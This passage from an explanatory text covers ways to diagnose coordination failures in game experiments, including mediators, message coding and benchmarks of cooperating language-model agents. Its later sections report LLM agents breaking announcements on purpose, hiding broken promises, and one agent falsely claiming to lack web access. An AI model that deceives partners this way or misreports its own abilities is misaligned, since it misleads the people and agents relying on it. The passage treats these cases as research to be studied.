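| The option draws attention to one player or outcome | An option too expensive, or too poor, to be worth using |
| Paying makes players avoid losses | A compulsory fee of the same size |
| Only optimists or cooperative people pay | Places or paid messages assigned at random, at the same price |
| An oath makes people kinder | The oath without messages |

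The experimenter also has to decide who can pay to send a signal. If only one player can, the theory is better supported, but that player's favourite outcome may stand out. This matters less in a stag hunt than in battle of the sexes, where a costly signal may settle who gives way while the players still prefer different outcomes.

The stag-hunt experiments with language models described earlier used free messages, so they don't show whether models would treat a message's price as evidence of a partner's plans. A price in points is also just a number in a model's instructions, so an experimenter should first check that the model stops paying when a message costs more than the model could gain by sending it, as most participants in Pittsburgh did.

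## Testing with a mediator or shared signal

In the battle of the sexes game, Pat and Chris could toss a coin they can both see to decide where to meet, as long as both understand that heads means the fight and tails means the opera. An experimenter can investigate why coordination broke down by giving the parties a neutral suggestion instead of a way to talk. If they then coordinate, they were probably willing to accept any of several outcomes but could not settle on one.

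Suggestions from a computer also involve no promises or contact between the players. This removes several of the reasons talk can help even when interests conflict.

### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann developed the theory of correlated equilibrium in the 1970s. In his model, a mediator draws an outcome at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying whenever the others obey. For two players, let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the mediator draws action *a* for the first player and *b* for the second. When told to play *a*, the first player has no reason to switch to another action *a*′ if the sum over all *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) × [payoff from (*a*, *b*) − payoff from (*a*′, *b*)] is at least zero.

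In battle of the sexes, neither player gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. After heads, both go to the fight, where Pat earns 3 and Chris earns 1, and either would earn 0 by going to the opera alone. After tails, both go to the opera and the payoffs are reversed, so each earns 2 on average.

Private advice can do better than a coin. Take a game of chicken with these payoffs:

| | B: mobilise | B: refrain |
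|---|---|---|
| **A: mobilise** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **A: refrain** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If the countries choose independently, each mobilises with probability 1/3 and earns 4.67 on average. Tossing a coin to decide who mobilises would give them slightly less, 4.5. If a mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at most one country mobilises, and both countries obey, each earns (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5 on average.

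A country that hears "mobilise" knows that its rival heard "refrain", so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A country that hears "refrain" knows only that its rival is equally likely to have heard either word. It earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 by mobilising. Each country therefore does best to obey, whichever word it hears.

The advice has to be private. If both countries could see the draw, each would know when the mediator had picked mutual restraint and would mobilise to earn 7 instead of 6.

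Everyone ignoring the signal is also an equilibrium, as with cheap talk. *Coordination via correlation*, an experiment with a shared signal in battle of the sexes, points out that a signal adds new equilibria and so can make the coordination problem worse. For example, a coin flip doesn't help Pat and Chris coordinate if they disagree about what heads means.

### Suggestions that people accept and refuse

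In van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio's *Credible assignments in coordination games* (1992), participants could not talk but received a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. Crawford reports that when three outcomes were equally good and fair, players coordinated 40% of the time without a suggestion and 98% of the time with one. Two people choosing at random among three options would match a third of the time. The rate was 17% to 25% when the suggested outcome was inefficient and 16% when it was unequal.

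Those low rates do not show that the players were confused, since they may have been aiming for an outcome they liked better. An experimenter should therefore suggest an outcome that is at least as good and as fair as the alternatives, and record what the players do instead if they refuse it.

Suggestions can also provide reassurance. In the stag hunt from *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, most participants failed to reach the better outcome without a suggestion, but most reached it every time with one. So a successful suggestion doesn't show whether the players needed a tie-breaker or reassurance, though both needs reflect strategic uncertainty.

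When players prefer different outcomes, even a fair draw leaves one of them with less. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, quote Schelling's remark that the white line down the middle of a road could sit well off-centre before the drivers it disadvantaged gained by ignoring it. They tested how much of this unfairness players would tolerate in six versions of battle of the sexes, with 288 participants in Istanbul. In each pair, a computer advised one player at random to insist and the other to give way. The last two columns below show what a player advised to give way would earn on average, given how often the favoured partners obeyed.

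| Payoffs if both obey | Obeyed when favoured | Obeyed when advised to give way | Earned by giving way | Earned by insisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which makes some people prefer nothing for both players to 1 for themselves and 13 for their partner. That fits the game with payoffs of 10 and 4, where a third of players refused even though they lost about 3 points on average by doing so. The explanation is less certain for the last two rows, where refusing earned players slightly more because a few favoured partners gave way unprompted, so either greed or fairness could have led them to refuse.

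Refusals that come mainly from the disadvantaged player are a sign of conflicting interests. Reporting only the overall rate of obedience would hide this pattern, because it averages the willing players with the unwilling ones.

### Distrust of the partner

A player may also disobey because they expect their partner to disobey. In the chicken game above, a country that hears "refrain" should obey only if its rival will mobilise with probability above 1/3, and a country that hears "mobilise" should obey only if that probability is below 1/3. If each expects the other to ignore the mediator, the advice is useless to both.

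In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma separated distrust from other motives by replacing human partners with programs. Participants received private advice in a game like chicken and were reluctant to follow some of it when playing with people. They did follow it when their partners were programs that always followed their own advice, even when another person received the program's earnings, so concern about someone else's payoff does not seem to explain the earlier reluctance. Cason and Sharma conclude that players disobeyed the advice with human partners because they were unsure what those partners would do.

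In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that players followed the advice they were given about 80% of the time, even with human partners. Given the game's payoffs, a player advised to back down would earn 21 on average from either action if the partner always obeyed. If partners obeyed only 80% of the time, disobeying would earn slightly more (22.8 against 22.2). Very little distrust was therefore enough to make disobeying sensible, and players with more at stake might have followed the advice with human partners too.

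Duffy and Feltovich's experiment varied the quality of the advice. In Pittsburgh, 192 participants played 20 rounds of chicken with private advice and 20 without. Each player earned 7 if both refrained and 0 if both mobilised. If only one mobilised, that player earned 9 and the other earned 3. Players knew the probabilities used to generate the advice. The fourth column shows how often players would have matched the advice if they had ignored it and chosen independently.

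| Advice | Odds of both refraining, one mobilising, both mobilising | Earnings if all obeyed | Matched by chance | Actually obeyed | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 5.39 |
| Alternate who mobilises | 0%, 100%, 0% | 6.00 | 50% | 67% | 5.65 |
| Good | 33%, 67%, 0% | 6.33 | 53% | 73% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 0%, 80%, 20% | 4.80 | 48% | 54% | 5.18 |
| Too good | 80%, 20%, 0% | 6.80 | 58% | 60% | 5.35 |

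The "too good" advice isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "refrain" can be 8/9 sure the partner heard it too. That player expects 8 from mobilising and only 6.6 from obeying. Players soon learned to ignore this advice, and in the last five rounds they obeyed it 51% of the time, so they were not simply doing what the experimenters seemed to want or aiming for the highest joint payoff.

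Testing advice as well as talk is useful. Talk raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma among students in the same city, although each player gained by defecting. Impersonal advice in chicken had almost no lasting effect when players gained by disobeying it. An improvement after advice is therefore somewhat better evidence of strategic uncertainty than an improvement after talk. The comparison is limited because the results come from different games, and none of these experiments tried both treatments in one game.

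Bad advice failed for a different reason. Obeying it was the best response to an obedient partner, but only barely. A player who heard "mobilise" could expect a payoff of 6 from obeying and 5.67 from disobeying. Both players were also worse off when they obeyed than when they chose independently. Players who reject such a suggestion reveal little about why they failed to coordinate without it.

Differences in earnings between the kinds of advice were not statistically significant, even though players clearly responded to two of them, so relying on earnings would mislead an experimenter. Counting how often each player followed the advice, and how often partners' choices matched the draw, is a much more sensitive test.

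#### Holding out for a compromise

In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared a public draw with private advice in a game of chicken designed so that both gave each player an average payoff of 14. Players obeyed the public draw 78% of the time and the private advice 72% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

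In chicken, players obeyed "mobilise", which would have earned them more than their partner, less often than "refrain" (69% against 88% with the public draw). In Istanbul, the favoured players had obeyed more often. The likeliest reason for the reversal is that chicken offers a compromise, in which both players refrain and earn 14 each, while battle of the sexes does not. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players gave up the larger share in the hope of reaching the equal outcome.

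*Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*, an earlier paper by three of the same economists, covers chicken and two forms of battle of the sexes. How often players followed the mediator's advice varied there too. According to Anbarcı and colleagues, the advice worked less well when players could see a cooperative outcome with a higher total payoff that the mediator never suggested.

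### What obedience and refusal indicate

These experiments suggest the following interpretations, as long as the advice is fair, easy to understand and leads to results at least as good as the players reach without it.

| What players do | Most likely cause of the breakdown |
|---|---|
| Both obey, whoever the draw favours | They lacked a tie-breaker or reassurance |
| They obey when favoured and refuse when asked to give way | Conflicting interests, including a dislike of unequal shares |
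| They refuse the larger share | They are aiming for a compromise that is not an equilibrium |
| They disobey with people but obey with a program that always obeys | Distrust of the partner |
| They disobey even with that program, at a cost to themselves | They do not understand the advice, or want something the payoffs leave out |

### Mediators who carry private information

When the breakdown comes from something only one player knows, a mediator can help by making messages less exact. A sender who would lie if the receiver learned everything may tell the truth if the mediator sometimes garbles the report.

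Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, tested this with two equally likely states, *s* and *t*. The receiver chooses one of three actions. Payoffs are the sender's, then the receiver's:

| State | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| *t* | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

With direct talk, a sender in state *t* would get Centre and earn 10 by telling the truth, but would earn 80 by claiming *s*. The receiver therefore cannot trust a report of *s* and always chooses Right. A mediator could instead pass on every report of *t* unchanged but turn half of all reports of *s* into *t*.

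1. If senders are honest, a receiver who hears *s* knows that it is true and chooses Left.
2. A receiver who hears *t* puts the chance of *t* at only 2/3. Right then earns 93.3 on average and Centre 80, so the receiver chooses Right.
3. A sender in state *t* therefore earns 130 by being honest and 105 on average by lying, and a sender in state *s* earns 85 by being honest and 60 by lying.

In theory, the mediator raises the receiver's average payoff from 95 to 100 and the sender's from 95 to 107.5. In the last ten of 60 rounds, senders in state *t* reported it 12% of the time with direct talk and 75% of the time with the mediator. But average earnings rose by only about 5 points for each role, to 86 for senders and 90 for receivers, so receivers would still have done better by ignoring every message and always choosing Right. About a fifth of receivers behaved as if the mediator were not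 there.

Blume, Lai and Lim's published version (2023) also reports that the mediator improved information sharing only when the wording of the available messages suited the garbling rule. Players who can't follow what a mediator does to their messages may seem to have nothing to tell each other.

If direct talk fails and garbled talk succeeds, the players had conflicting interests over how much information to reveal but still stood to gain from sharing some of it. A mediator who only suggested an action, without first collecting the players' reports, would not have detected this. Better information doesn't guarantee a better outcome, however. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs negotiate over a resource, with each player knowing only their own strength. According to Blume, Lai and Lim's 2024 encyclopedia entry on mediated talk, the mediator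 made players more honest but, contrary to theory, did not make peaceful settlements more likely.

### Mediators with power, and AI agents

All the mediators described so far could only advise. A mediator who can fine people, move money between them or act on their behalf changes the game, and so tests something else. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such arrangements with six language models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used earlier. Without any added mechanism, the models defected throughout.

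One mechanism let players delegate their decision to a mediator, whose public plan could depend on who else had delegated. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player defects, both choices earn 1. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating and may gain.

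Another mechanism let players agree on payments that depended on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues found delegation and payments the most effective mechanisms for producing cooperation between capable models, ahead of repeated play and reputation. This is useful for designing a system of agents, but a mechanism's success does not by itself show why a group of agents failed. A delegate that reacts to the other player's choice removes both the risk of being exploited and the opportunity to exploit, so it would repair a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter therefore has to try plain advice first. If advice fails and delegation or payments succeed, the agents were able to cooperate but conflicting interests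 or distrust had stopped them.

No published experiment seems to have given language models private advice drawn from a correlated equilibrium. Such an experiment would need three changes to the design used with human subjects.

Ordinary software should make the random draw. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that language-model agents have difficulty randomising, so a model acting as mediator might keep favouring the same player. The same difficulty could keep two agents from breaking a tie on their own, in which case a coin toss would help by making up for their inability to randomise.

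The silent arm also needs a benchmark, because copies of one model may choose alike without any signal. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compares the payoffs of agents that have no channel and no history with the payoffs from independent random choice. Agents that score above this level must be coordinating through something other than an explicit signal. In battle of the sexes, that would mean meeting more than 37.5% of the time.

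Language models are trained to follow instructions, so they may obey a mediator for that reason alone. Duffy and Feltovich's "too good" advice is a convenient control for this. A model that keeps refraining when mobilising would earn it more may just be following instructions. If so, its obedience to good advice would be weak evidence that it had been unsure of its partner.

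## Reading the messages to find the cause

Comparing play with and without a communication channel shows whether talk changed the outcome. If players can write freely, their messages can also be evidence of why coordination failed. A player who writes "I'm worried you'll back out" and one who writes "why should I be the one to give way?" are probably stuck for different reasons, even if both get the same bad result.

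Anyone who reads a transcript after a failure can usually find a story to fit the failure. Researchers guard against this by coding the messages, which means sorting them into fixed categories that they can count and compare with what the players did. Brandts, Cooper and Rott (2019), in *Communication in laboratory experiments*, discuss this analysis as part of designing an experiment, alongside the choice of channel. Coding is slow and expensive. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, found only 96 articles in major economics journals from 2000 to 2025 that measured the content of free-form messages.

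### Choosing the categories

Researchers should derive the categories from the possible causes of the breakdown and write them down before reading the transcripts. Eight cover most of what matters here:

| Category | Example | Cause it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Let's both hunt stag" | Incapacity, if nobody makes one | Players may think the plan is obvious |
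| Question | "What will you do?" | Strategic uncertainty | Stalling |
| Commitment | "I promise I'll be there" | Conflicting interests, if the player breaks it | Inability to carry it out |
| Demand | "It's my turn to choose" | Conflicting interests | An attempt to break a tie |
| Threat | "Back off or we mobilise" | Conflicting interests | Fear of the other side |
| Refusal | "I won't do that" | Conflicting interests | Disbelief that the partner will do their part |
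| Doubt about the partner | "How do I know you'll come?" | Strategic uncertainty | An excuse for a choice already made |
| Misreading of the rules | "We both win if I stay home" | Incapacity | A deliberate misstatement |

DeCaro's *Codebook for Analyzing Content and Function of Communication in Social-Ecological Dilemma Experiments* lists ready-made categories for messages in group dilemmas, including small talk, information exchange, warnings, threats and proposals. Researchers who don't know what to expect can read a random part of the transcripts, settle their categories, and then code only the rest, because the categories will fit the transcripts they were drawn from too well.

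Coders also need context. Wegener (2021), in *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments*, notes that "okay" can be a promise or empty talk, depending on the question it answers. In an experiment that Baranski and colleagues recoded, group leaders wrote things like "same as before", which coders can't interpret without seeing the previous round. Coders should see the whole conversation and any earlier rounds, but not the choices that followed the messages they are coding, because knowing that a deal collapsed can lead them to read doubt into those messages.

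### Measuring agreement between coders

At least two people should code the messages separately. Suppose two coders each read 100 messages and mark those that express doubt about the partner:

| | Coder B: doubt | Coder B: no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: doubt** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no doubt** | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 messages. Each marks 30% of the messages as expressing doubt, so if they marked them at random they would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance the coders reached, which here is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. By the usual convention, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement and one above 0.8 is almost perfect, so these coders need a clearer definition of doubt.

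Kappa can be misleadingly low for rare categories. If two coders each mark three threats in 100 messages and have only one in common, they agree on 96% of messages, but kappa is just 0.31. Baranski and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is designed for this problem and would be about 0.96 here. Neither number shows that the coders disagreed about most of the threats, so it is best to print the small table of the coders' counts as well.

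### Paying coders to match one another

In the earlier trust game, where player B could promise to roll a die, one of the experimenters decided which messages were promises. Houser and Xiao (2010), in *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, proposed a less subjective method. A large group of people classify each message, and each person earns money if their answer matches the group's most common one. The reward encourages them to judge how other readers would take the message, which is probably also how its recipient took it.

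This method is itself a coordination game, so coders could earn the full reward by marking everything as a promise. That is unlikely if they cannot talk to each other, but they may settle on a superficial cue. Chen and Houser (2016) used the method in *Promises and lies*, with 93 evaluators and 80 handwritten messages from a three-player trust game. Evaluators were more likely to call longer messages promises.

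Evaluators also predicted whether each writer would cooperate or take all the money. They expected writers to keep 71% of their promises, but writers kept only 58%. The evaluators' predictions about individual promises were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. They trusted promises that mentioned money as much as other promises, although writers kept only 7 of the 22 that mentioned money, compared with 29 of the other 40.

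Readers can agree that a message is a promise without being able to tell whether its writer means it. The classification still gave some information about who would cooperate, because only a third of those who wrote empty talk did.

### Testing whether the categories predict failure

Researchers should then check whether each category is more common before failures than before successes. Coding errors make such differences look smaller than they are. In a simulation by Baranski and colleagues, half the messages have some feature, and readers take an action 25% of the time after a message with the feature and 10% of the time after one without it. If a coder classifies each message correctly with probability *a*, the measured difference is on average (2*a* − 1) × 15 percentage points. A coder who is right 90% of the time will find a difference of 12 points on average.

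They then simulated a language model that imitated this coder instead of classifying the messages independently. The two agreed substantially (kappa of 0.64), but the model was right only 75.6% of the time, so the difference shrank to less than 8 points. With 225 messages, the typical *p*-value rose from 0.019 with the coder's classifications to 0.137 with the model's. Two codings can therefore agree well and still understate a real effect by half, and a category that fails to predict breakdowns may just have been coded badly.

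A message category may predict breakdowns without describing their cause. For example, a player who has already decided to defect may write a vague message because of that decision.

### Language models as coders

Baranski and colleagues also compared real language models with people as coders. Three student assistants and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) recoded messages from three published experiments. Averaged over 16 categories, kappa was 0.75 between the models' majority coding and the assistants', and 0.68 between the assistants' majority coding and the original coding. The models cost $185 and took about 7.5 hours, while the assistants cost more than $1,000 and took over five weeks.

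In the 81 written messages from the trust game, the original coder counted 48 promises, the assistants 55, and the models 51. All three codings supported the original finding that pairs cooperated more often after a promise.

The models did worst in a three-player bargaining game, where one category covered talk of two players sharing the money and leaving out the third. The assistants found such talk in 40% of conversations, but the models found it in only 20.5%. The models missed shorthand that the players had invented, such as "50-50 me you?", which the assistants understood. When the researchers explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models found such talk in 43% of conversations and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Adding examples on which all the assistants had agreed did not help, and having the models rewrite their own instructions helped little.

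Today's models may do better, but their training data won't contain private vocabulary that a group has just invented. Baranski and colleagues recommend that people code a sample of the messages first, to find expressions that the models misread. They also found that adding a different model improves the coding more than asking the same one again, though only modestly, probably because the models share biases. If the players are language models too, a coder from the same model family may share their misunderstandings.

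### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Researchers have drawn up general lists of the ways teams of AI agents fail. The best known is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which has 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups of these: poor system design, such as agents that violate their assigned roles; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another's input; and inadequate checking of results. Cemri and colleagues' human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the full collection has 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, labeled by a language model.

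*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' limitations and finds that several teams independently arrived at overlapping categories, which is some evidence that they are real. But the categories describe where the work went wrong and usually don't explain why. For example, one of Cemri and colleagues' failure modes is withholding information. An agent might do this to gain an advantage, because it doubts that its partner will use the information well, or because it doesn't notice that its partner needs it. Annotators could apply this label with a high kappa without knowing which of these was the cause.

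Researchers also need to check successful runs for the same failure modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own agents and found that incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, this error occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. If half of all runs fail, a GPT-OSS-120B run with this error has a 65% chance of having failed, so the error is much weaker evidence of failure than the 94% suggests.

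An experimenter may also want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores for methods that try to find this out. Step accuracy is how often a method finds the exact step where the run went wrong, and agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent. In a 40-message exchange between two agents taking turns, a random guess names the right agent half the time and the right step one time in 40.

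The usual benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method tested on it was markedly worse at identifying the step where the error occurred than the agent responsible. This makes diagnosis harder because the cause often depends on what an agent had read just before its error. The benchmark's answers are also uncertain. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that human annotators often disagree about who was to blame, and *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models given identical material disagreed about the detailed causes. A newer benchmark, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), combines several annotations of each run and scores the reasons that models give, though the scorer is a language model.

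*Who Broke the System?* looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure. A coordination breakdown may have no such step. If two hunters both chase rabbits, correcting one choice leaves that hunter waiting alone for a stag. A method that must name one culprit will still blame one of the hunters, even though neither choice was decisive.

#### Comparing messages with logs

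Messages can also be false, whether or not the sender knows it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with its own files and tools. One agent told the others it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could fetch pages another way. A second agent reported that an expert's statement was "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted had the document.

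Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that nobody can tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent did. To code the runs, they first used software to tag events such as contacting another agent, then read the runs and refined a list of 20 failure modes, and finally checked the important labels against the logs. For a coordination test, the logs help most with claims of inability, because they can show whether an agent tried and failed or never tried.

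### Private plans and written reasoning

Players choose their messages to influence each other, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones. A player who wants a larger share may talk about risk instead because it sounds more reasonable than greed. Counting messages that express doubt will therefore tend to overstate strategic uncertainty.

Language models can write down their intentions before they speak to anyone, as the agents in *When Agents Lie* did. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent had already planned to say one thing and do another. In the diner's dilemma, the bill-splitting game described earlier, more than 96% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were premeditated, and so were not reactions to anything the agents had heard that round.

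GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to leave volunteering to the others as they showed they were willing to do it. If so, it kept or broke its announcements depending on what it expected from the others, and a coder who saw only the broken announcements would have missed how they differed from premeditated ones.

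However, the plans are not a direct record of motives. The planning prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The prompt for the final choice then repeated the plan, so the plan may have influenced the action as well as predicted it. An experimenter could check this by rerunning the final choice with the plan removed or reversed. If the action stays the same, the written plan did not cause it.

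Shi and colleagues call the plans self-reported because a model's text may not reflect the computation behind its choice, and they cite research in which models' internal states differed from what they wrote. Written reasoning can also leave things out. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, for example, most models never acknowledged their broken promises. So a plan that openly describes a deception is fairly good evidence of one, but the lack of any such description is only weak evidence of honesty.

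### One exchange under two codings

Suppose two firms, North and South, could each switch to a new technical standard that pays off only if both switch. North proposes that they both switch by Friday. South replies that it is keen, "but it only makes sense for us if you go first". North answers that it would "rather not go first either", and neither firm switches.

| Part of the exchange | One coder | Another coder |
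|---|---|---|
| South is keen | Sincere interest | Politeness |
| South will switch only if North goes first | Doubt: South fears being the only one to switch | Demand: South wants North to bear the early costs |
| North would rather not go first either | Doubt | Refusal |
| Cause of the breakdown | Strategic uncertainty | Conflicting interests |

Both codings are reasonable. Two coders trained by the same researcher might agree on either one and report a high kappa, so adding coders would not settle which to use. The payoffs might help. If the firm that switches second saves money by learning from the other's mistakes, South's reply could express both doubt and a demand, and coders should be free to mark both.

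The two readings also predict different behaviour. The experimenter could offer the firms a contract under which both switch on the same day or neither does. If they only feared being left alone, both should sign. If South still insists on going second, it probably wanted North to pay for the mistakes.

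## When added communication changes nothing

When two parties keep reaching a bad outcome, letting them talk may not help even if both want the same thing. Talk removes doubt only if one party sends a useful message and the other reads it, believes it and can act on it. If any of these steps fails, the outcome stays the same, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that the parties' interests conflict.

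### Coding agents that gained nothing from talking

CooperBench, which tests pairs of AI coding agents as they add features to the same program, is a good example of this because the agents' goals conflict so little. For each of 34 starting points, Khatua and colleagues wrote between 2 and 12 features, and one version of the program that included them all and passed every test, so a joint solution always existed. Each of the 652 tasks combines two of these features. In 77% of tasks, the separately written solutions clashed, so the agents could not safely ignore each other.

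The agents worked at the same time, and any message appeared automatically in the partner's next prompt. Software then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent tried to build both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no channel | Two agents, channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
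| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The agents used the channel, spending up to a fifth of their steps on it, but they mostly discussed where to edit rather than what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add different options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent correctly said that its option should be off by default, the other later reported it as on, and neither noticed the contradiction. The prompt may have encouraged the focus on line numbers, because it told agents to avoid clashes by naming exact files and line numbers but did not ask them to agree on a design.

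The way success was measured also hid a benefit of communication. When the two versions conflicted, the software first tried keeping both sets of changes, then used a small model to resolve any remaining conflicts. Without these repairs, communication raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. With them, so many pairs that had not communicated succeeded that the difference disappeared. Communication can therefore have no measurable effect when something else already fixes the same problems.

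Khatua and colleagues trace the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, broken commitments and poor communication, not to rivalry. They support this in a later conference paper, where they report that pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

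### Other explanations and how to check them

| Why talk changed nothing | Check |
|---|---|
| The players did not use the channel | Count the messages that recipients read before acting |
| Messages did not match the senders' plans | Compare each message with what its sender did |
| Recipients ignored the messages | Repeat the recipient's choice with a different message |
| Everyone settled on babbling | Replace one player with a program that always announces its true plan, and tell the others |
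| Players could not keep their promises | Have software carry out the promised actions |
| The risk was too great | Reduce the loss from being let down, then test talk again |
| There was little left to gain | Compare the silent arm with the best result these players can reach |
| The menu could not express what players needed to say | Add to the menu or allow free conversation |

#### Unread messages

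Counting the messages players send can be misleading. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of newer coding agents requests from two programmers. Some requests were complementary, so the two pieces of code had to fit together. Others called for conflicting changes to the same code, although a version satisfying both existed.

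Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 exchanged messages in both directions in at least 94% of runs. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before they first edited the code. They mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn.

The same agents did better when each also received the partner's request word for word and was told to solve both problems together. They succeeded on 56% of the clashing pairs and 83% of the complementary ones, up from 20% and 63% with ordinary messaging. Lack of ability therefore explains only part of the original failure. Not all of the improvement came from better coordination, because in 15% of conversations one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

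#### Signalling and listening

Researchers who trained small neural networks to invent their own languages had to work out whether the networks were really communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed two requirements in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. The first is positive signalling, which means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, and the second is positive listening, which means that the messages change what the recipient does.

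Speaker consistency, one measure of signalling, is how much a message reduces uncertainty about its sender's next action. If *p*(*a*, *m*) is how often action *a* and message *m* occur together, speaker consistency is the sum over all pairs of *p*(*a*, *m*) × ln[*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*m*))]. With two actions, it ranges from 0, when messages carry no information about the sender's next action, to 0.69, when a sender uses both actions equally often and always announces the one it will take. A score of 0 does not prove that messages were useless, because senders who always say "stag" and always hunt it also score 0, although their messages may reassure a nervous partner.

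To measure listening, the experimenter must change the message, keep everything else the same and record how much the recipient's choice changes. Lowe and colleagues called this effect the causal influence of communication. The 2020 review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports that only a high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for listening.

Lowe and colleagues showed why it matters to measure both whether messages match the sender's actions and whether they affect the recipient. They trained pairs of networks on games whose payoffs changed every round. In games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But speaker consistency was also 0.20 when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. In 89% of these games,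 changing the message had almost no effect on the recipient.

The apparent signalling was a side effect of using the same network layers to choose both actions and messages. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. Recipients lost little by ignoring the messages, since they could predict the partner's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

Lorè and colleagues replayed a language model's decision with a different message, which directly measures how much the message affects the decision. The new message should be a plausible alternative rather than a blank, because Lowe and colleagues warn that removing an input can disrupt a network even when the input was useless.

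A player who never looks at a message and one who reads and rejects it both have a causal influence score of zero. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts the second player as listening, and this distinction helps diagnose why coordination broke down. A player who rejects a message may distrust its sender, while one who never looks at it has no opinion about the sender's honesty.

If messages are uninformative and everyone ignores them, the players may have settled on babbling. Pairing them with a program that always tells the truth helps test this. In a stag hunt, players who learn that the program is truthful should start to follow its messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, selfish players will believe the program and defect anyway.

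#### Promises, risk and room for improvement

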